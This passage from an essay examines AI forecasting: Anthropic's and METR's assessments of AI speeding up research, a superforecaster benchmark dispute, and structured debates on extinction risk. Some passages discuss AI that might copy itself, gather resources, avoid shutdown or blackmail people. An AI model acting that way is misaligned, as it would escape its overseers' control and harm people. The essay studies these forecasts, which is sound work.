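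METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which is true of 1.97 but would be just as true of 1.2. In its review, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold on July 15, the date the report applied to, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold. METR was therefore criticising how much reassurance the public wording gave, and did not accuse Anthropic of inventing a result.

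Anthropic strengthened its wording that autumn in its registration statement, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5. On November 10 Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It also removed its statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

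One day before that last filing, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two documents don't contradict each other, because an individual model can fall short of the threshold even if the company expects its research as a whole to reach it. But Anthropic didn't describe the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and its forecasts are among the material it removed from METR's assessment.

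Anthropic may have had several reasons for changing the wording. US law lets investors sue over important facts that a company leaves out of a registration statement, so silence is riskier there than in a voluntary safety report. METR's criticism may have pushed Anthropic to be more candid, or new data may have changed its mind. The new wording could also help to sell shares, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research sounds like a good investment. On November 17, Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), so each extra dollar on the share price was worth about $800 million to the company.

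The same company can also exaggerate what its AI can do while understating the danger, because investors want AI that is capable but not deadly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company in its original filing by mentioning existential risk only briefly and playing down the danger. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the filing does warn of "existential risk to humanity". Long lists of risks are a poor guide to what executives fear, because companies include them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

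Anthropic's redactions are just as hard to interpret. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercial information that could help rivals speed up. He may well be sincere, but the redactions would also suit a company that wanted to avoid regulation. Outsiders can't tell which motive is at work without seeing what Anthropic removed.

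Many outsiders suspect Anthropic of exaggerating. When it reported that its heaviest AI users gave a median estimate of a twofold speed-up from AI, contributors to a forum discussion in *wunan's shortform* doubted the figure, partly because METR's 2025 trial had found that developers overestimated how much AI helped them. By October 2026, staff who answered informal polls on the company's chat system said its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

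A personal speed-up of 12 times looks inflated beside a mere doubling of the company's pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how both could be true. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Models improve because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding them takes both researchers' labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $C$. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

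$$\sqrt{L \times C}$$

With $C$ unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate for tripling to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The estimate depends on simple assumptions and Cotra calls it very uncertain, but it means the staff's answer isn't obviously a boast.

Actions that cost money can be better evidence of belief than words. In October 2026, the campaigner Nathan Calvin publicly criticised Anthropic for, among other things, drafting a federal bill that would override parts of state AI laws. Amodei replied publicly with a list of safety measures that had been expensive for the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these included backing California's AI law, strict filters against biological misuse, delaying a model and refusing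 to sell to companies based in China. Amodei conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. A company may support a costly rule because it fears AI, or because the rule will cost a smaller rival more. Still, advertising is cheaper than these measures, so the list is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic talks about danger only as advertising.

### What researchers gain

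Most researchers have less money at stake than founders, but they compete for grants, jobs and attention. A machine learning professor benefits when funders expect rapid progress, and a safety researcher benefits when funders expect danger as well. Academics also risk their reputations if they promise too much, as their predecessors did before the AI winters. These pressures conflict, so we cannot tell whether someone gains more from high or low expectations of AI just by knowing that they are an AI researcher.

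Bold predictions can bring lasting attention with little harm to a forecaster's reputation. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at both the University of Toronto and Google, called for an end to training radiologists because he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the US rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed. That verdict is fair for his advice about training but less clearly fair for his claim about ability, because a program could read scans better than a radiologist while hospitals still needed more radiologists. Hinton's reputation survived, and he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

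Experts also have an interest in the value of their own skills. If this shaped their forecasts, they should underrate machines and beginners in their own field. But the virologists overestimated novices in the laboratory trial, and the developers METR studied overestimated AI. Employees' forecasts fit the theory better. US workers were more optimistic than executives about jobs at their firms, though their knowledge of their own work could also explain that.

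Comparing people with the same knowledge but different stakes would help show whether incentives affect predictions. A programmer who plans to retire next year knows as much about programming as a 45-year-old colleague but has less to lose from automation. If incentives matter, the younger programmer should predict a later date for the automation of programming. Older people may be slower to try new tools, so researchers would have to allow for age, perhaps by also asking both programmers about accountants' jobs.

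### The dispute over AI and superforecasters

Superforecasters face a direct commercial threat from AI that predicts as well as they do. LEAP recruited its superforecasters from Good Judgment's list, and the company sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and companies. In 2026 Good Judgment argued publicly with the Forecasting Research Institute about whether AI had caught up with superforecasters.

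The institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions about future events and compares them with superforecasters who took part in July 2024. In February 2026 it published a LEAP survey on when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on the subject. Later that year it announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark.

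The institute's case depends on scoring AI systems and human forecasters on the same scale. The AI systems answer newer questions than the 2024 forecasters did, so the institute adjusts everyone's Brier scores for question difficulty. This lets it test new models every two weeks without paying superforecasters each time. It acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human scores age, and has promised a new round with superforecasters.

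Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's blog post omitted an important passage from the full report. Many of the forecasters who expected an early win for AI also thought it would mean little. They wrote that the benchmark contains many questions about weather, sport and financial data, on which AI benefits from quick access to numbers. One warned that if the institute tests enough systems, one will eventually pass by luck. Suppose 20 systems are slightly worse than superforecasters and each has an independent 5% chance of a lucky score. The chance that at least one passes is

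$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas the company's clients pay for teams that discuss questions and revise their forecasts. The company also suspects AI of copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts, for example, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been given. Copying a good market can earn a good score, but a client who can already see the price gains nothing from the copy.

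Good Judgment's evidence that its own forecasters remain ahead is weaker. It cites a Financial Times comparison on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market, and says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut came, so they scored a perfect 0, but a market forecast of 92% would have scored 0.0064, which is almost as good. Without a cut, they would have scored 1 and the market about 0.85. The 100% forecast had a better expected score only if the true chance of a cut was above 96%, which can't be determined from one meeting.

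Good Judgment also presents its figures favourably. Early in 2026, superforecasters had an error score of 0.40 on ForecastBench's market questions, and the best AI had 0.59. Good Judgment describes the superforecasters as "almost 50% more accurate". The AI's error was nearly 50% larger, which means the superforecasters' error was only about a third smaller.

Good Judgment gains if clients believe that people still forecast best, and the institute gains attention if its benchmark records a historic moment. Neither interest makes an argument wrong, and the point about the ageing 2024 scores would be just as good coming from a company that sold AI forecasts. Individual superforecasters have the most to lose if AI catches up, yet they gave the earliest date for this of any group in LEAP, which pays for accuracy. That counts against the idea that they are simply defending their trade, although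 they may find defeat easier to predict if they believe it won't mean much.

### Detecting an incentive effect

To detect an incentive effect, researchers need to change what people gain from an answer without changing what they know, for example by changing the audience. The two versions of Anthropic's August report come close to this. Anthropic described the same period to the public and to a confidential reader, and was more willing in private to concede that it might have passed a factor of two. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic also had to remove confidential details from the public version. A better test would be to ask lab staff for the same forecast twice, in random order, once anonymously and once under their names. Anthropic's poll of its own staff was internal, so their high expectations for 2030 were probably more than a sales pitch, though they could still be wishful.

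Bets and payments for accuracy give people a financial reason to say what they believe. METR paid for accurate forecasts of its 2025 developer trial, and the economists and AI specialists were still far too optimistic, so they were probably sincere. But METR had no unpaid group for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the payments made any difference. An experiment could test this by promising a random half of the respondents payment for accuracy and comparing their forecasts with those of the rest. This would work only for questions that resolve soon enough for the payment to matter.

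People with similar interests also bet against each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both built careers on the dangers of AI, so their shared interest in AI safety can't explain why they disagreed about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than Christiano did, and Google DeepMind's system reached the gold standard in July 2025 with 35 points out of 42.

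An ordinary bet is too small to change what company leaders say. If a bold forecast raises the value of a founder's $10 billion stake by 0.1%, the founder gains $10 million on paper, far more than they would lose on a $10,000 bet. Share sales involve larger sums. Under the terms Anthropic proposed on November 17, existing shareholders would sell only about 3% of the shares on offer. Shareholders who believe in the company would probably sell little, but insiders also hold shares because of tax, restrictions on selling or a wish to keep control.

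Testing for wishful thinking requires a different experiment, because people like Finn would accept the bet. Researchers could randomly give half the participants a certificate worth $500 if AI passes a particular test by a set date, then show everyone the same evidence and pay everyone for accuracy. If the certificate holders gave AI a better chance of passing, the prospect of a gain would have changed their beliefs. None of the surveys of AI forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI Impacts or Anthropic randomly assigned stakes like this. Even a clear result would give only a rough lower limit on how much wishful thinking affects founders, who have spent years on their companies and have far more than $500 to lose.

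## What remains after opponents have argued

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid people who disagree about AI to argue with each other, though nobody has randomly given people a stake in AI to see whether their forecasts change. Long, structured argument should shrink a disagreement that comes from missing information or unclear terms, so any disagreement that remains must have another cause. That cause could be different starting assumptions, distrust of the other side or reluctance to back down.

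The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions can't disagree about a probability once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Each person treats the other's estimate as a sign of evidence they haven't seen, and adjusts, so in theory they don't need to argue. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the result and calls the requirement of identical starting assumptions problematic. Real people may also doubt that their opponents are rational.

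### The tournament of 2022

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though other accounts swap the two numbers. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues write in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading labs, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank staff who study threats to humanity in general.

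Participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers combined these into mixed teams, and finally each team read another team's reasons. People could revise their forecasts at every stage, so the organisers could compare participants' forecasts before and after they met the other side. The organisers gave prizes for accuracy and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

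The table shows the median forecasts for AI.

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

Experts gave higher probabilities of extinction than superforecasters did for every cause in the tournament, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. The groups disagreed much less about whether anyone would survive one. The experts' medians imply that about one AI catastrophe in four would kill everyone, and the superforecasters' medians imply about one in six.

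Neither group persuaded the other much, despite the months of discussion and the prizes. Some participants blamed the tournament. Damien Laird wrote that the teams' comments and chat messages dwindled over the months. McCluskey, who had found many superforecasters dismissive of AI, admitted he had been "unprepared to explain" why AI was underrated, after spending so much time among people who already thought so. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction and had to absorb them while forecasting a dozen other subjects. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

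### Paying for forecasts about 2100

A prize for accurately forecasting events in 2100 would come too late to benefit the forecaster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to existential risks, because feedback is slow and reliable early signs are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used, avoids the wait by rewarding people for predicting what another group of forecasters will say.

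Suppose the organisers split forecasters into two groups that can't talk to each other. They ask Hana, in the first group, to predict the second group's median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, and her penalty is the squared error. Hana thinks the true risk is 2% and expects the second group to be capable and careful, so she predicts that their median will also be 2%. If it turns out to be 1%, her penalty is $(2-1)^2 = 1$, and the organisers can pay out that week.

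Reciprocal scoring works badly when one person has noticed something that the others have missed. If Hana has evidence that the risk is 10% but expects the second group to say 1%, she can expect a penalty of $(10-1)^2 = 81$ for answering honestly and no penalty for saying 1%. The method rewards knowledge of the prevailing view and does not penalize mistakes that both groups share. This is a serious weakness for forecasts of AI risk, because the people most worried about AI believe that most others have overlooked something.

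### Eight weeks on one question

Rosenberg and colleagues ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, partly to find out whether poor engagement had caused the stalemate. It was an adversarial collaboration solely about AI, in which opponents worked together to identify why they disagreed and what evidence would change their minds.

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the XPT (nine superforecasters and two domain experts). All of them had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and given good reasons. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, suggested the first names for this concerned group.

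Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, summarised the opponent's view and looked for questions that might change either person's mind. Moderators led about 35 of these calls. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century in history. Most sceptics also questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

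Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but the debate explains only part of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, by 55 points in total, and nobody in that group raised theirs. Three of the six, who account for 38 of those points, cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and leading figures in the field had signed a public statement about the danger. One participant's estimate fell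 from 60% to 30% partly for that reason.

A few people changed their minds because of something they learned in the project. One concerned participant had based an estimate partly on how often other human species died out after *Homo sapiens* arrived. After finding that the record was less bleak than expected, this participant lowered the estimate from 22.9% to 17.5%. One sceptic nearly tripled an estimate, from 0.4% to 1.1%, after thinking about how risky the transition from human to AI supremacy could be. But the sceptics' changes mostly cancelled out, with five raising their estimates, four lowering them and one correcting a typing error.

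The participants seem to have understood each other fairly well. In a survey at the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists mostly matched. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long chains of theory, and the sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was unsolved and that competition would make companies careless. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Some participants also complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

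### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030, and tested the most promising ones with conditional forecasts.

Let $U$ be an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and let $C$ be some event that might happen by 2030. Participants gave their probabilities for $U$, for $C$, and for $U$ if $C$ happens. The organisers then calculated what each person must believe if $C$ does not happen, because

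$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

An ideal crux is an event whose likelihood two people disagree about but whose consequences they agree on. Rosenberg and colleagues invent Alice, who is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the risk of catastrophe at 60%, and Bob, who gives AGI a 1% chance and also puts the risk at 1%. They disagree only about whether AGI will arrive. Both think the risk would be 60% if it did, so its arrival would end their disagreement.

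The best real crux was much weaker. It was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table shows the answers of a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Rosenberg and colleagues chose this pair because the crux reduced their disagreement by the median amount.

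| Forecast | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, as things stand | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if METR does not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To work out how far apart Blake and Yael should expect to be in 2030, the organisers needed one probability for the METR finding. They combined the pair's odds with a geometric mean, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then

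$$0.222 \times 30.3 + 0.778 \times 19.2 \approx 21.7$$

Resolving the crux would close about one point of the 22.7-point gap. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that it would close 5.35% of the gap, or about 1.2 points, using a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities.

Almost all of that reduction comes from Yael becoming less worried if METR finds nothing. Yael thinks the finding is more likely than the pair's combined estimate of 22.2%, so at the combined odds Yael's worry should fall on average. If the two had agreed on the odds, the expected gap in percentage points would not have shrunk at all. Each person's two possible future forecasts, weighted by their odds, have to average out to the present one, so two people who agree on the odds can't expect to end up closer if the same person would be more worried either way.

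Because their estimates are low, the sceptics should also see little chance of any crux raising those estimates sharply. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The median sceptic said that the METR finding would raise the risk tenfold, to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance of happening. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and their estimate of the risk would still be 25% if it happened. Some in that group thought the finding would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others thought it would be reassuring that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

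Many events that people argue about in public turned out to be poor cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate of the risk if the US economy grew by 4% a year up to 2030, or if a law required AI to be tested before release. The median sceptic saw a 20% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the median concerned participant saw a 10% chance. If AI succeeded, the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and the median concerned participant would put it at 20%, which is almost as far apart as before.

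Aumann's proof doesn't apply to the two groups, because they trust each other's judgement too little. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't change their estimates at all, and one explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". If the median superforecaster raised their estimate to 5% or more, the median sceptic's would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

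### The burden of proof

The two groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely alongside something much more intelligent than themselves, since the arrival of humans had been fatal for large mammals on most continents.

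This choice of default can have a huge effect on the final number. Suppose a sceptic thinks that a catastrophe requires five separate things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance. The risk is

$$0.25^5 \approx 0.1\%$$

Suppose a concerned participant thinks that survival requires five separate things to go right, each with a 94.4% chance. The risk is

$$1 - 0.944^5 \approx 25\%$$

These are the two groups' medians at the start of the project. The sceptic in this example thinks each failure is fairly likely, and the concerned participant is optimistic about every safeguard, yet their estimates differ by a factor of 250. Arguing about any one step would barely help, because they disagree about whether the steps lead to disaster or away from it. (Real steps would also affect each other, which makes multiplying them less reliable.)

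The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, such as the claim that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to stay switched on and gather resources. Sceptics replied that such arguments show that something could happen, not that it is likely, and wanted to see an AI behave that way.

One commenter suggested that the concerned group's reliance on theory may come from what it predicts more than from temperament. People who predict a break with history can't point to a precedent, so they have to explain why the future will be different. Another agreed but thought this didn't help the group's case, because long, complicated arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

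### How fast the world can change

Disagreement about how capable AI will become explains little of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

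Sceptics expected obstacles during the intervening centuries. They expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. They thought robots would improve more slowly than software, and that an AI would need robots to gain power over the physical world. They gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance. Concerned participants replied that an AI could act through computer systems or by paying and blackmailing people, and that AI as capable as humans would quickly speed up the development of better AI.

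The groups' forecasts were closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included disasters less extreme than extinction. The list was human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table shows each group's median probability that at least one of these would happen in each period.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
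|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. The last row suggests that both groups thought AI could well go badly wrong but disagreed about when. They agree partly because the row combines very different outcomes. The concerned group's median for the chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. The groups also disagreed about disasters short of extinction. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period this century, and sceptics gave 1%.

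Agreeing on the number may also matter less for policy than it seems. Several sceptics said they were worried about AI and considered a 1% risk high. One thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

### Which arguments reach ML researchers

The sceptics in 2023 were mostly generalists, and machine-learning (ML) researchers may respond to different arguments. In a small pilot in 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory AI safety materials to 28 researchers who had published at leading ML conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each piece, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces written by and for ML researchers to philosophical ones.

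These ratings don't show that anyone changed their mind, and a reader may like a piece because it requires them to believe less. Field's experiment tested whether short readings change minds, but it was too small to detect a modest effect. Neither study provides much evidence about the field as a whole. But if ML researchers do discount philosophical arguments, giving them more of those arguments would be a poor test of whether they can be persuaded.

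Arguments can change even stubborn beliefs when there are facts to present. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which a chatbot answered people's particular reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, and their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. The Moon landing left plenty of records to show someone who thinks it was faked, but people who argue about AI in 2100 have far fewer facts to offer each other, so their failure to agree doesn't show that either side is unusually closed-minded.

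The stalemate over AI looks fairly ordinary, because scientists who run experiments with their opponents don't always agree afterwards either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such projects had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Many of the last group thought they had learned under what conditions each theory held.

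### Whether starting assumptions explain the rest

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups have fundamental differences of worldview that go beyond AI. Their project is good evidence against the idea that sceptics disagree simply because they have never heard the case for concern. It is weaker evidence that different starting assumptions explain the disagreement, because the project inferred this from failing to find another cause, and it didn't test every other cause. Participants kept their careers, friends and reputations throughout, so social pressure could also have discouraged them from changing their minds.

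The small sample makes some of the detailed results unreliable. The organisers repeatedly drew random groups of 11 from the answers they had to see whether the same questions would rank highest, and the order of many of the cruxes was mostly noise. The lack of agreement is better supported, since the XPT found the same thing with 169 people.

A more serious objection is that the organisers chose both groups for disagreeing. People who had already heard some of the arguments in the XPT and stayed below 1% were probably harder to persuade than the average superforecaster. In the comments on the institute's summary, one superforecaster thought that an argument which fails to persuade careful people after many hours is probably weaker than its supporters believe. A concerned participant replied that failing to persuade people picked for their scepticism is very different from failing to persuade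 a random group. The superforecaster pointed out that the XPT had not picked its superforecasters for scepticism, and that they hadn't changed their views much either. That is a reasonable answer, but it relies on the XPT, and the second project was meant to fix that tournament's poor engagement.

Track records don't settle whose judgement deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned theirs on questions that mostly resolved within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

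The estimate that the best crux would close only about 5% of the gap is also uncertain, because people may be bad at predicting how they will react to news. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to have little effect on their risk estimates, but several lowered their estimates within weeks because policymakers had started to pay attention. Their answers also depended on how much time they had to think. With ten minutes, the median concerned participant said two escalating disasters caused by AI would raise the risk to 37%. With an hour, the median answer to almost the same question was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without any disasters.

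The 5% figure also applies to only one question at a time. The organisers didn't ask what people would believe if several surprising things happened together. If ten unrelated cruxes each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40% of the original gap ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). Real cruxes overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower, but one weak crux doesn't show that all the evidence available by 2030 will be weak.

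Even the METR question may be hard to resolve. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what it means for an AI to avoid being shut down. It could mean starting a new copy when somebody switches one off, which is fairly easy, or breaking into secure data centres and running there, which is much harder, especially for a model that needs specialised hardware. If METR reported only the easier ability, Blake and Yael could end up arguing about definitions again, with Blake calling the result trivial and Yael calling it a warning.

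The arguments also date from 2023, when participants were discussing what systems like GPT-4 might lead to and sceptics said they wanted demonstrations. Since then, LEAP's superforecasters have raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as experts have. They are different people from the 2023 participants and answered a different question, and a bigger effect on society needn't mean a higher risk of extinction. Still, the change suggests that superforecasters respond to evidence, although their starting assumptions make them slow to accept a theory.

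If that is right, disagreement about what AI can do should keep shrinking as systems improve, but disagreement about extinction may last much longer. Tests of new models can show that AI is capable, and perhaps that it sometimes resists control, but no safe test can show that AI would kill everyone. People have to judge that question by analogy and theory, where the two groups differ most.

Researchers could check whether this is a general difference in worldview. One commenter suspected that the concerned group might accept long theoretical arguments only about AI, which would look more like attachment to a cause. The same 22 people could read a theoretical argument and a list of historical precedents on subjects unrelated to AI, such as fusion power or the spread of a new crop disease, and then make forecasts. If the concerned group gave more weight to theory there as well, a general habit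 of reasoning would be the better explanation. If the two groups gave similar answers, their disagreement would be specific to AI.

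## Whose forecasts have come true

The superforecasters and experts who failed to persuade each other in the XPT also made forecasts about the next few years. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved and could be scored. The resolved questions covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and that superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result on each test.

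| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition problems for school students | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY: questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups instead overestimated progress on climate technology, and this time experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

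In both fields, experts expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. General optimism about technology would have produced the same pattern, so the experts' better results on AI don't prove that they understood AI better.

Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could easily explain that gap. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

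Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the recent trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend. The questions favored the rules, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Extending a trend also can't predict that the trend is about to break, which is what people who argue about AI most want to know.

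### What one gold medal is worth

Both groups did badly on the Olympiad question, as their Brier scores show (lower is better):

$$\text{Superforecasters: } (0.023 - 1)^2 \approx 0.955$$

$$\text{Experts: } (0.086 - 1)^2 \approx 0.835$$

An answer of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts were a little less wrong.

The likelihood ratio is a better measure of how much the result favours one group over the other. It divides the probability one group gave to the outcome by the probability the other gave:

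$$\frac{0.086}{0.023} \approx 3.7$$

An observer who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI should, after the gold medal, favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, a probability of 79%. That evidence is useful but not overwhelming, and because the probabilities are so small, a slight change in either forecast would alter the ratio considerably. If superforecasters had said 3.3% instead of 2.3%, it would have been 2.6 to 1. The calculation also compares only these two groups. A forecaster who had said 50% would have beaten the experts by 5.8 to 1.

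The four AI tests were not independent, because they mostly depended on how fast language models would improve. Their ratios, about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7, therefore can't be multiplied to get a combined ratio. The product, about 65 to 1, would be nearly conclusive if the tests were independent.

Suppose Ivo gives fast improvement a 25% chance and Jana gives it 10%. Both believe that fast improvement would produce all four results and slow improvement would produce none. When all four happen, the evidence favours Ivo by $0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5$ to 1. Treating the results as independent would give $2.5^4 \approx 39$ to 1, although Ivo was right about only one thing, the speed of improvement. Real benchmarks are less tightly linked, since a model could improve at exams without improving at Olympiad proofs. The four results are therefore stronger evidence than a single result, but much weaker than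 65 to 1.

### Forecasts made since 2025

The XPT forecasts date from before ChatGPT, but forecasters mostly still underestimated AI progress after seeing it, according to Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI and sits on the LEAP panel. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks anyone who had assumed that what leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

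Several of LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026 have already been overtaken.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
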